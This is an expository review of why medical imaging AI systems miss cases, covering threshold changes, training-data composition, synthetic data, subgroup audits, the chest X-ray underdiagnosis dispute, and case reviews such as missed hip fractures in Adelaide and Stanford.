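Park and colleagues changed the threshold of a commercial product, VUNO Med-FundusDx. Their first author works for its manufacturer, VUNO. The product's three target diseases are diabetic retinopathy, blocked retinal veins and age-related macular degeneration. Three eye specialists had already read all 6,904 photographs without AI, so the researchers could simulate an AI-assisted clinic by changing each specialist's verdict to "negative" wherever the software had found nothing.

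The researchers judged each specialist against the other two and left out images on which those two disagreed. The software's threshold for each disease came from earlier data, where it was meant to give 99% sensitivity. In the simulated clinic, the specialists' average sensitivity fell from 91.7% to 88.4% for diabetic retinopathy and from 85.7% to 84.5% for macular degeneration, and stayed at 98.1% for blocked veins. But specialists had to read only about 7% to 17% of the images, depending on the disease.

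These percentages are based on very few images. The published rates imply that the software classified as negative 15 of the 417 images in which all three specialists saw diabetic retinopathy, and eight of the 552 in which all three saw macular degeneration. On these images, the software's own sensitivity for diabetic retinopathy was 96.4%, below the 99% its makers were aiming for when they set the threshold.

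Park and colleagues then lowered the thresholds to target 99.5% sensitivity. For diabetic retinopathy, the loss of sensitivity shrank from about three points to about one, recovering roughly ten of the 15 images. The share of images that specialists had to read rose only from 7–8% to 8–9%. For macular degeneration, that share rose from 14–17% to 18–22%, with little gain in sensitivity. Evidently, most of the missed diabetic cases had scored just below the old threshold, while most of the missed macular cases had scored much lower.

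The review of the 12 images that the software passed as free of all three diseases gives some idea why. The specialists had labelled seven of them as macular degeneration, but three of these were the short-sighted eyes with doubtful labels. Lowering the threshold is the wrong remedy for such images, since a low score for macular degeneration is correct. The other four did show macular degeneration, all in late forms, including one with severe scarring. The remaining five were diabetic images, including one of an eye with scar tissue and one of an eye that had already had laser treatment.

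If a case of late disease looks unusual and gets a very low score, a gap in the training data would explain the score better than the labelling problem that Park and colleagues emphasise. The simulation may also make the software look safer than it is, because it leaves out disputed cases. These made up 6% to 12% of the images for macular degeneration, and they are the cases a system is most likely to get wrong.

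### Changing who is in the training set

The opposite experiment changes the training data and either keeps the same method of choosing a threshold or uses no threshold. In an early example, *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks on chest X-rays from men only, from women only and from mixtures of the two. They kept the total number of images and the number with each disease the same, and repeated the experiment 20 times with different random selections.

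Models trained on one sex had lower AUCs on the other. A training set with 25% of one sex still gave significantly worse results for that sex than an even mixture did. Training on an even mixture worked about as well for each sex as training on that sex alone. These results are good evidence that the make-up of the training set can affect how well a model separates sick from healthy patients, but they do not show how many patients a system would miss at a given threshold.

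Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the experiment on the same two public collections, NIH and CheXpert, with one image per patient. For pneumothorax in the NIH collection, the models did worse on women even when trained on women alone. In CheXpert, they did worse on men. Cropping the breasts out of the images, to test whether breast tissue causes the gap by hiding part of the lungs, did not close it. Models trained on either collection showed a large gap only when tested on NIH images, so something about those images or their labels must contribute, and adding more women to the training set would not correct it. Weng and colleagues also found signs that many NIH images labelled "no finding" do show disease.

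Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to predict when the make-up of the training set matters. They further trained models that had already learned a task, using sets of a fixed size and varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. Models detecting fluid around the lung did equally well on older patients whether or not the new set included any. For skin lesions, accuracy on images from one source was almost ten points lower when the set contained none from that source. Knowing which groups were scarce in the original training set, or which the model initially performed poorly on, did not help predict where adding images would improve results. For example, X-rays of patients with medical devices such as tubes made up less than 20% of the original training images, yet adding more of them brought no improvement.

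Their explanation concerns the way a network represents images internally, as long lists of numbers. If two groups of patients with the same diagnosis have similar representations, what the network learns from one group also works for the other. If the representations differ, the network needs examples of both. Let ε be the largest difference between the two groups in the probability that a representation falls in any given region, with the diagnosis held fixed. For two models that share their representations and differ only in the final layer, Alloula and colleagues prove that

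change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the mix of groups can alter a group's accuracy by at most four percentage points. In the experiments, groups defined by the type of image, such as front or side X-rays, usually differed more than groups defined by sex or ethnicity. With two large radiology models, balancing the training set by view or procedure raised the average accuracy of the groups by two to three points, while balancing by sex or race had almost no effect. A developer who can add only a limited number of images might therefore do better to look for missing scanners and views than for missing kinds of patient. However, the effects were small, and the total number of cases was fixed, so the experiments tested replacing some cases with others, not adding more.

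The same mechanism can protect a group from wrong labels. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes experiments in which investigators relabelled a quarter of the diseased patients in one group as healthy before training, then tested the models on correct labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly when the models could not easily distinguish the groups, because they learned what the disease looks like from the correctly labelled group. When the models could easily distinguish the groups, they learned the wrong labels for the affected group.

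### Adding real cases

More training data of the usual kind may include very few of the abnormal cases that a model misses. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) reports training a model on between 5% and 100% of the available kidney scans. As the training set grew, the AUC for telling whether a kidney had a cyst rose from about 0.55 to about 0.80. Detection of individual solid lesions, which were scarce, stayed close to noise level at every training size. The paper attributes this to the small number of solid lesions and recommends collecting more of them specifically, but does not yet show that this works.

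*Developing an artificial intelligence tool for detecting fractures of child abuse* describes retraining BoneView, a fracture-detection program, on 526 X-ray studies of young children, because the injuries typical of abuse differ from ordinary fractures. On 132 other studies, sensitivity rose from 44% to 52% and specificity from 61% to 67%. Lowering the threshold could not have raised both, which suggests that the model itself improved. The AUC also rose, from 0.46 to 0.55, but the two confidence intervals overlap and both include chance level. A few hundred relevant cases were not enough to produce a useful tool.

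Comparing models at the same rate of false alarms is a fairer way to measure the effect of new data. *A Novel Deep Learning-Based (3D U-Net Model) Automated Pulmonary Nodule Detection Tool* makes this comparison for lung nodules on CT. Adding a public collection of scans to one hospital's training data raised sensitivity from 83% to 90% with the same number of false alarms per scan, so the threshold cannot explain the gain.

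Retraining can also lose cases that the old model caught. In *A Candidate Verification Gate for Reducing False-Positive Staging*, investigators retrained a pressure ulcer detector with additional images that contained no ulcers. False detections fell from 344 to 81, while the number of ulcers found, out of 110, fell only from 107 to 106. The new model missed three ulcers that the old one had found, but found two that the old one had missed. A hospital that compares only overall sensitivity before and after an update would not see this exchange. Such exchanges also mean that when a retrained model catches one previously missed case, the new data may not be the reason. *Impact of synthetic data on training a deep learning model* shows a breast cancer that a model recognised only after artificial images were added to its training data, which is a helpful illustration but weak evidence on its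 own.

Adding training data from another hospital can make a model less accurate for some patients. *When More is Less* (2023) combined four public chest X-ray collections in pairs and tested nine labels. In 43% of settings, a model trained on two hospitals had lower accuracy in its worst group than a model trained on one. If a disease is more common at one hospital, a model can learn to recognise that hospital's images and treat them as a sign of the disease. It will then tend to miss sick patients from the other hospital. Balancing the data sometimes removed the problem.

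Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, found similarly inconsistent results using the records of intensive-care patients at 12 American hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital and then added 1,000 from another. Accuracy for Black patients rose by 4.2 points on average with the best choice of second hospital and fell by 4.1 with the worst. Neither the hospital with the most Black patients nor the one with the most similar patients was reliably a good choice.

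Accuracy tended to be better when the share of patients whom the model classified as positive was closer to the share who actually were. Some of this link is built in, because the gap between the two shares can never be larger than the error rate. Still, it suggests that new data often helped by moving scores up or down relative to a fixed threshold, which recalibration might achieve without new data. However, when Tan and colleagues tried recalibration, a bad choice of added data could still make the model worse. They write that combining recalibration with added data improved the worst-case results, but their figures show this only for White patients. For Black patients, the worst-case change worsened from −4.1 to −5.9 points, and for patients in the "other" category from −3.4 to −13.0. The 200 patients used for recalibration came from the same mixture of hospitals as the training data,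 which may be why the correction did not suit the hospital in question.

Small groups make such results hard to interpret. In a second set of records, adding emergency patients to a model for urgent admissions lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points. Only 17 urgent patients were Black, so the drop amounts to less than one patient.

### Adding artificial cases

If real cases are too rare to collect, a developer can generate artificial images of them. *One-shot synthesis of rare gastrointestinal lesions improves diagnostic accuracy and clinical training* (2025) reports a sensitivity of 98.8% for rare gut lesions when 20% of images without the lesion raised a false alarm. That is 8.8 percentage points higher than with ordinary augmentation, which adds slightly altered copies of real images. *SurgRFO* (2026) reports higher sensitivity at low false alarm rates for surgical items left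 inside patients, after the investigators inserted artificial objects into artificial X-rays. Both comparisons limit false alarms, so a lower threshold probably doesn't explain the higher sensitivity.

Artificial examples seem to help most where real ones are fewest. In *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025), models trained first on artificial X-rays and then on real ones gained most when the set of real images was smallest. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) found the same with written case histories. Real cases covered only 3.5% of diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and adding artificial cases raised this to 32.8%. Diagnostic accuracy improved by 7.3% for these diseases, more than for any other group. Artificial examples can also help when the real collection is large. *Improving Performance,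 Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) added up to 565,000 artificial X-rays to 66,000 real ones and reports better results on most outside collections.

An image generator trained on only a few real cases can learn little about how those cases vary. Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, tested this with 362 photographs of injuries staged on actors in make-up and on mannequins. They used several generators to expand the training set to 2,000 images per category and compared the results with ordinary augmentation. Every method started from the same real photographs, and the test photographs were all real. No generator did consistently better than ordinary augmentation across five tasks. Some generators copied their training images, and others produced bodies with impossible anatomy. Other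 images looked convincing but showed simple, typical injuries that were easier to classify than real ones. Such images are unlikely to teach a model to recognise the unusual cases it misses. The photographs came from a project on robots for disaster rescue, where lighting and camera angle vary far more than in a radiology department, so generators may do better with standard medical scans.

Even with standard scans, training partly on artificial ones can worsen results. In *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026), models for detecting blood clots in the lungs had lower AUCs when trained on a mixture of real and artificial scans than when trained on real scans alone. The difference was small on one test set and clearer on the other.

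The same artificial data can help one network and harm another. In *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?* (2026), a study of recognizing rare genetic diseases from children's faces, one network ranked the right disease first in 13.3% of cases after training on artificial faces and in 9.9% after training on real ones. For another network, the figures were 11.5% and 15.9%. Using the same photographs to choose the best version of a model and to measure its performance tends to make the result look better than it would on new patients. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same 558 photographs for both purposes with every model in *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping*.

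### From an experiment to a hospital

An experiment of this kind shows what a change does to a particular model. M6 caught cases that M5 missed, which proves that M5's scores had separated those cases well enough for a lower threshold to catch them. It does not prove that M5's training was adequate, since a better model might have caught the same cases with far fewer false alarms. If new training data raise sensitivity at an unchanged false alarm rate, the old model's training could have been improved. If they raise sensitivity only at a fixed score threshold, the scores may just have shifted upwards, and the false alarm rate is needed to distinguish between the two explanations.

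These experiments do not show why a commercial system with secret training data missed a case. Lowering the threshold caught most of the missed diabetic retinopathy in Seoul, but a hospital can infer little from that about a chest X-ray product, or even about the same retinal software used with different cameras. The threshold that should have given 99% sensitivity gave 96.4% on photographs from a hospital whose images were not used to set it.

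Researchers often have no second dataset on which to repeat a result for a rare disease. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) compared models across datasets from several countries, but tested each finding it classed as rare (prevalence below 1%) in only one of them. Developers with few positive cases also risk choosing the wrong model. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, which reports on a competition to detect early oesophageal cancer, warns that validation results can be unstable or too optimistic when positive cases are scarce. Some of the competition's training images also had marks left by the removal of patients' details, while the test images did not. A network can learn to rely on such marks as easily as on the signs of a tumour, but they are absent from images in the clinic.

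## Audits that search stored cases for groups the model misses

A hospital that can't retrain its AI system can still run it on old cases with known diagnoses and look for groups of patients whose conditions it misses unusually often. This is called a subgroup audit, and it can find such groups even when the system's average results are good. However, the auditor only observes the system and has to infer the cause from the pattern of errors.

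### One label for several kinds of case

Training labels are usually coarse. "Lung cancer" covers solid and partly solid tumours, at the centre of the lung or near its edge, and a model may recognise one kind well and another badly. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It occurs when a dataset contains kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately, and the overall figures hide poor results on one of them. The paper reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important groups and describes three ways to search for such groups.

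In schema completion, an expert lists the important subtypes in advance and labels the test cases accordingly. The team did this for hip fractures, where a model with a near-perfect AUC was weaker on subtle fractures, and for MURA, a public collection of limb X-rays labeled only "normal" or "abnormal". A model trained on MURA had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for X-rays showing metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, even though degenerative disease was about four times as common as hardware. The labels were a likelier problem than the number of examples, because they marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, compared with 92% of the fractures. More images with labels of the same quality would probably not have helped much. Schema completion is also limited to the subtypes the expert thinks of.

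In error auditing, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for something they have in common. A radiologist did this with a model that detects pneumothorax on chest X-rays from the NIH collection, and noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model had apparently learned to treat the drain as a sign of the disease, which is easy to do when 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set have one. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, so the model was worst on the patients who most needed it. (The overall AUC was 0.87. With drains in 80% of cases it should be about 0.91, so the published figures may not all refer to the same images.)

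In algorithmic measurement, a program groups similar cases and an expert examines the groups with many errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped cases by the network's internal numerical representation of each image, then compared a group with many errors to one with few. This worked well for pneumothorax, where 17% of the patients in the high-error group had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. It failed for MURA, where hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error group and 26% of the low-error group, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%. An expert would have learned little from comparing those two groups.

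### A current method, step by step

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues developed this third approach further in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026). They trained a network to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays from CheXpert Plus, a large public collection, and then searched for groups in which it performed badly.

The method first runs each X-ray through CLIP, a general-purpose network trained on ordinary pictures and text, which turns the image into a long list of numbers. A standard statistical technique shortens the list, and the method then adds the heart model's own score to it. Because CLIP was not built to find enlarged hearts, its numbers can also reflect tubes, side views and other features that the heart model might ignore.

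Next, a clustering program divides 22,263 validation images into 15 groups. For an image with appearance *z* and score *ŷ*, the probability of belonging to group *s* is proportional to

P(*s*) × P(*z* | *s*) × P(*ŷ* | *s*)^γ,

where P(*s*) is the share of images in the group and the other two terms describe how typical the image's appearance and score are of that group. The larger γ is, the more the score counts. The program adjusts the groups until they fit the images as well as possible. It does not use the diagnoses, so a hospital could also assign new patients to groups before anyone knows who is ill.

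The investigators check whether the model really does worse on a group by assigning 22,281 separate test images to the 15 groups and comparing each group with all the other images. They use a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence the more comparisons one makes, to guard against chance findings. They then check the patient records to see whether each group contains unusually many men, side views, pacemakers and so on.

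The table gives results for four of the 15 groups at a threshold of 0.5.

| Group | Features more common in it | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | | 47% | 94% | 0.86 |
| A5 | High scores | 98% | 2% | 0.67 |
| A0 | High body mass index, men | 10% | 95% | 0.77 |
| A14 | Tubes and other support devices | 15% | 98% | 0.82 |
| A6 | No strong link to any recorded feature | 22% | 96% | 0.82 |

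Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the 15 groups, but only from 39% to 60% when Bissoto and colleagues divided the same images by recorded details such as sex, age, race and view. In seven of the 15 groups, sensitivity differed significantly from that of the remaining images, but the AUC differed significantly only in A5. For most of those seven groups, there is therefore no clear evidence that the model is worse at separating sick from healthy patients.

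The team also tested the method on groups they had created. They added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to some X-rays. Each mark appeared far more often on X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart, so that a model would learn to rely on it. The method recovered all four combinations of tag and lines without any information about them. This is reassuring, but the marks were designed to have a strong effect, and real weaknesses may be much subtler.

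### False leads

The method groups images partly by the model's score, and this alone creates some of the differences between groups. In the worked example, healthy scores follow N(0,1) and diseased scores follow N(2,1). If patients who score at least 1 are separated from those who score less, sensitivity at a threshold of 1 is 100% in the high-scoring group and zero in the low-scoring group, even though the model is equally good for everyone. The AUC drops from 0.92 to 0.80 in both groups, because comparisons within a group leave out the easiest pairs, a diseased patient with a high score and a healthy patient with a low one.

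A5 looks a lot like the high scorers in this example, because the model flagged almost everybody in it, sick or healthy. Ten of the 15 groups also have a lower AUC than the test images as a whole, as one would expect from sorting by score. The wide range of sensitivities is therefore weaker evidence of hidden weaknesses than it appears. A useful comparison would be to sort the images by score alone and measure how much sensitivity varies between those groups.

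Poor accuracy in a group may come from false alarms rather than missed cases. An earlier study, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), found a group of 738 skin lesions in which a cancer model classified only 5% correctly. Just 17 of these lesions were malignant, so the model must have wrongly flagged nearly all of the 721 benign ones. These false alarms are a serious fault, but they would need a quite different remedy from missed cancers.

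The groups an audit finds depend on the auditor's choices. When the team replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a similar network trained on medical data, the gaps in performance were about as large but the groups had different features. Four groups were now linked to lung diseases, compared with none before. BiomedCLIP also produced a group of older patients, but none linked to body mass index. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which presents a rival method, warns that the number of groups strongly affects their quality and that researchers often choose the number by rule of thumb. Bissoto and colleagues always used 15 groups.

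Some weaknesses may not form a group. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that a network's internal representation often suppresses the image irregularities that cause the model to fail, so clustering cannot find them. This would apply especially to subtle differences in how a machine takes or processes an image.

Even a real group can be hard to act on if nobody can tell what its members have in common. Groups A4 and A14 have similar recorded features, yet the model's sensitivity is 39% in A4 and 15% in A14. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that an expert review the images in such a group, and that the hospital meanwhile send new patients who fall into it to a specialist. Nobody knows how often discovery methods fail on real patients in general, because the true groups are unknown.

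### When patient details are missing

Many hospitals and manufacturers lack the records needed to interpret a group that an audit finds. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI devices approved in the United States, which found that fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% came with results by age.

*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a partial solution called CAPRA, which uses additional networks to estimate details such as a patient's age band, the view or the image quality from the image itself. CAPRA then corrects the estimated probabilities using a small set of cases with complete records, and forms groups from the corrected probabilities. Li and colleagues compared these groups with groups based only on the appearance of the images. For each collection, they measured how often the groups agreed with the recorded detail most closely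 tied to the model's failures, and how much performance differed between groups.

| | Retinal photographs | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, appearance only | 38% | 29% | 72% |
| Agreement, CAPRA | 83% | 82% | 71% |
| Gap between groups, true records | 5 points | 33 points | 6 points |
| Gap between groups, appearance only | 39 points | 51 points | 81 points |
| Gap between groups, CAPRA | 19 points | 11 points | 23 points |

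Groups based on appearance alone had by far the largest gaps but often had little to do with the recorded detail, so a large gap doesn't prove that a method has found something meaningful. These gaps may reflect real weaknesses of some other kind, but a hospital that took them for differences between, say, age groups would be badly misled. CAPRA agreed better with the records for retinal photographs and skin lesions, but it overstated the gap in two collections and understated it in the third. It also requires someone to decide in advance which details might matter, so it could not have found the chest drains unless someone had already thought of them. On the retinal photographs, most of the benefit came once 2% to 5% of the cases had records.

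### The dispute over underdiagnosis

The dispute over chest X-rays mentioned earlier began with a subgroup audit by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained models on three public collections, separately and combined (707,626 images in total), and grouped patients by recorded details. They counted a patient as underdiagnosed if the model predicted "no finding" but the label recorded a disease. In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, American public insurance for people with low incomes. Rates were often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups.

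The team's claim that the models selectively underdiagnose these groups has support beyond the lower false alarm rates described earlier. Women and younger patients had higher underdiagnosis rates in two of the three collections and in the combined one. In the third, from the NIH, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, but few of its patients were that old, and the NIH hospital admits people only for diseases it is studying. Doctors are also known to underdiagnose some of the same groups. Because the labels come from doctors' reports, a model could learn the doctors' omissions and add errors of its own.

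Bernhardt and colleagues' objection about the labels is stronger than their objection about age, prevalence and a shared threshold. The training and test images came from the same collections, so any bias in the labels affects both. If doctors' omissions have corrupted the labels, the test cannot measure how often the model misses disease. If the labels are correct, the test is valid, but the model cannot have learned underdiagnosis from them. Many labels are unreliable. A program extracted them from written reports, and when radiologists checked its "no finding" labels in one collection, its F1 score was only 0.76. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that this test cannot show whether the models are fair, without claiming that they are.

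*Nature Medicine* also published a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), and a reply to both. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already answered part of the criticism in the original paper. They argued that a higher miss rate harms a group even if lower prevalence explains it, since a sick patient whom a triage system passes over waits longer either way. They also objected to using a different threshold for each group. MIMIC-CXR divides patients by two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic groups and three types of insurance, which gives 180 combinations, many with too few patients to set a threshold reliably. Making missed cases and false alarms equally common in every group might even require deliberately worsening results for some patients.

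Which group seems to be worse off also depends on the measure. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues calculated what share of patients with a "no finding" result were ill, and by this measure women did better than men and the young better than the old. The earlier example of two groups with different prevalence shows how two measures can rank groups differently. The system missed a smaller share of the sick in the group with more disease, but a negative result was less reliable there, because 2.1% of the unflagged patients were ill, compared with 0.9% in the other group.

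Bernhardt and colleagues have the better argument about the cause of the gaps. The audit shows that the models missed more of the labelled disease in certain groups at one threshold, but it can't separate the effects of prevalence, threshold and wrong labels. It does give some evidence against a simple shortage of examples as the cause. Women made up 48% of the images in MIMIC-CXR and still had a higher rate of underdiagnosis than men, and the smallest combined groups did not consistently have the worst results. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues are still right that a hospital should know about such a gap before it uses a system to decide which patients wait.

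Later studies have often found similar gaps without establishing their cause. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that the underdiagnosis rate differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more underdiagnosis again had fewer false alarms. But young and old women also differ greatly in how often they are ill, which is the explanation Bernhardt and colleagues proposed. *Evaluate underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis bias of deep learning model* (2023) found disparities in a glaucoma model that affected women and people under 60, and left open whether poor calibration was involved.

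Differences in prevalence may partly explain the results of the study of enlarged hearts by Bissoto and colleagues. Sensitivity was 60% for Black patients, compared with 47% overall, and specificity was 89%, compared with 94% overall, while the AUC was the same. The published figures imply that about a fifth of the X-rays from Black patients were labelled "enlarged heart", compared with about 15% overall. A model that gives higher scores where the disease is more common would, at a single threshold, miss a smaller share of cases among Black patients but raise more false alarms, as happened here. Lotfinia and colleagues compared models within single hospitals and also found clearer differences between race groups in false alarms than in AUC.

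How a hospital takes its X-rays may also contribute to underdiagnosis bias. Li and colleagues cite 2024 work by William Lotter in which reducing the influence of image acquisition settings reduced this bias. If people from different groups tend to be X-rayed on different machines or in different positions, part of an apparent difference between patients comes from how the images were taken.

### Reading a group's scores

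An auditor can't tell from a group's sensitivity alone whether the threshold or the training caused the misses. In the study of enlarged hearts, groups A0 and A14 had similar sensitivities of 10% and 15%, but probably for different reasons. A0's specificity was 95%, close to the overall 94%. The model caught a far smaller share of sick patients in A0 than overall at about the same false alarm rate, so it probably separates sick from healthy patients less well in this group. A14's specificity was 98%, which leaves room for a lower threshold. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, as in the worked example, lowering A14's threshold until specificity fell to 94% would raise its sensitivity to between 30% and 40%, closing about half or more of the gap to the overall sensitivity.

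This is a rough calculation from summary figures. A0's apparent problem rests on only about 35 patients with an enlarged heart, a number inferred from the published margin of error, and A0's lower AUC was not statistically significant. An auditor with access to the scores could answer the question directly by reporting each group's sensitivity and false alarm rate at several thresholds, along with its number of sick patients. Without these figures, a hospital can't tell whether to ask the manufacturer for a different threshold or a different model.

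Poor separation would not prove that the model needs more examples, because wrong labels or uninformative images can also cause it. Retraining is a more direct test, and Bissoto and colleagues tried it for group A10, which contained many patients with pacemakers. They retrained the model to reduce its error in whichever group it handled worst, without adding any images. On 200 test images with pacemaker annotations, the average of sensitivity and specificity rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. This gain is encouraging, but with so few images it could easily be due to chance.

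Surveys of published research can't fill this gap either. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 review, attributed 38% of the instances of bias it collected to unrepresentative data and 19% to labels. According to the review, these figures measure how often researchers report a source of bias, not how much of the performance difference it causes.

The main practical obstacle is finding enough cases. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) advises developers to decide in advance how precise an estimate must be and calculate how many cases that requires. It also recommends collecting all routine cases, including unusual ones, at several laboratories over a period such as a year. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, an auditor needs roughly 140 patients with the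 disease in each group. For a rare subtype, as with the rare cancer in the earlier example, that can mean searching hundreds of thousands of records.

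## Reviews of individual missed cases and incident reports

Most hospitals will never collect enough cases of a rare disease for a subgroup audit. They are more likely to have a handful of missed cases and a few specialists who can study each one closely. These specialists can use details that databases do not record, such as an old bone disease or a badly stained slide. However, they often see the image and the diagnosis but not the system's score, and they can suggest explanations for a miss much more easily than they can test them.

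### How a panel looks for a cause

*Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021) describes the medical algorithmic audit, a procedure for such reviews that Oakden-Rayner designed with Xiaoxuan Liu and four other colleagues. The auditors start by writing down what the system is for and how it should benefit patients. They then map the patient's route through the clinic and list the ways each step could fail, which engineers call failure modes and effects analysis. They rank the possible failures by severity and frequency, and sometimes also by how likely staff are to notice them in time. Next they collect the test data and earlier evaluations and, if possible, get access to the software so that they can run new cases through it.

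The central step is to review every missed case and every false alarm for shared features. A shared feature may point to a failure mode, a condition under which the system fails repeatedly. Auditors also need cases that the system classified correctly, because a feature that is just as common in those cases does not explain the errors. They then test subgroups and, where they can, deliberately alter images to provoke errors.

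The remedy depends on who carries out the audit. A developer can retrain the model, change the threshold or change the intended use. A hospital can add human oversight, restrict the system to certain patients or stop using it. Liu and colleagues warn that people who know little about AI may blame the algorithm for every error, including those caused by poor images or misuse.

### Nine missed hip fractures

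Oakden-Rayner and another team applied the procedure to a model that detects hip fractures. The model had learned from 45,786 X-ray images of single hips taken at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. On 400 other images, half of them showing a fracture, its AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. The team had used earlier data to choose a threshold of 0.62, meant to match the most sensitive human reader. At this threshold the model missed nine of the 200 fractures and raised one false alarm.

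The team had listed types of fracture in advance, by location and by how far the bone had moved, and found that the model had no serious weakness on any of them. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, then looked through the ten errors and noticed that several of the hips had abnormal bones or joints. To check whether this mattered, Oakden-Rayner searched the 400 images for all such hips, including those the model had classified correctly. Six had either Paget's disease, which deforms bone, or a badly misshapen femoral head. The model was wrong on three of the six (two missed fractures and the false alarm), an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall.

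If the usual error rate of 2.5% applied to these hips, three or more errors in six would occur only about three times in 10,000. But this calculation assumes a group chosen beforehand, and Oakden-Rayner chose this one because the errors had drawn attention to it. Six cases are also compatible with a true error rate between 12% and 88%. The team rightly treats the result as a lead, and following it up would require new X-rays of patients with these conditions.

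Of the other seven missed fractures, one surprised the team because the bone was so clearly out of place. Oakden-Rayner suggests that the broken pieces happened to form a smooth curve like Shenton's line, which doctors look for as a sign of an intact hip. This idea came partly from heatmaps of the image areas that most influenced the model, and Oakden-Rayner calls it speculative. Caution is justified because, according to another paper in the same thesis, a heatmap shows which areas influenced a model but not whether that influence was reasonable, so it explains little about any single decision. The remaining six misses had nothing obvious in common, so the review found a plausible shared cause for two of the nine.

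### Working out where the missed cases scored

None of these explanations shows whether a lower threshold would have caught the fractures. The team did not publish the scores of the missed cases, but one can learn something about them from the AUC. Let *s* be the sensitivity, *a* the probability that a flagged patient scores higher than a random healthy one, and *m* the same probability for a missed patient. Then

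AUC = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *m*.

Every flagged patient scores higher than every unflagged healthy patient, so *a* must lie between the specificity and 1, which is enough to calculate a range for *m*. If *m* is close to 100%, the missed patients scored higher than most healthy ones, and a lower threshold would catch many of them with a modest increase in false alarms. If *m* is close to 50%, the scores distinguish missed patients from healthy ones no better than chance.

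The table applies this to the hip model in Adelaide, the same model at Stanford University's hospital in California, and the model for skin cancer surgery that missed 22 tumours at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands.

| | Missed | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fractures, Adelaide | 9 of 200 | 95.5% | 99.5% | 0.994 | 87–97% |
| Hip fractures, Stanford | 10 of 40 | 75.0% | 100% | 0.98 | about 92% |
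| Skin tumours, Radboud | 22 of 114 | 80.7% | 99.0% | 0.919 | 58–62% |

In Adelaide, most of the missed fractures evidently scored higher than most healthy hips, and the surprising one probably did too. The AUC was 1.0 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures, so if that fracture belonged to either group, it must have scored higher than nearly all the healthy hips. A lower threshold would then have caught it with few extra false alarms, whatever had lowered its score.

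The Stanford result is more clearly a threshold problem. At a threshold of 0.62, the model missed a quarter of the fractures, which Oakden-Rayner considers enough to make it unusable there. When the team lowered the threshold to 0.0001, sensitivity rose to 97.4% and specificity was still 87.8%. They chose this threshold on the same 81 images, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. The team had no explanation for the shift, but Case B above, where a new scanner lowers every score, would look similar.

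Some of the missed Stanford fractures must have had very low scores, since the team had to lower the threshold so far to catch them. Yet these scores were higher than those of most healthy hips at the same hospital. A panel reviewing one of these misses could easily have wrongly concluded from the score that the model had completely failed to recognise the fracture.

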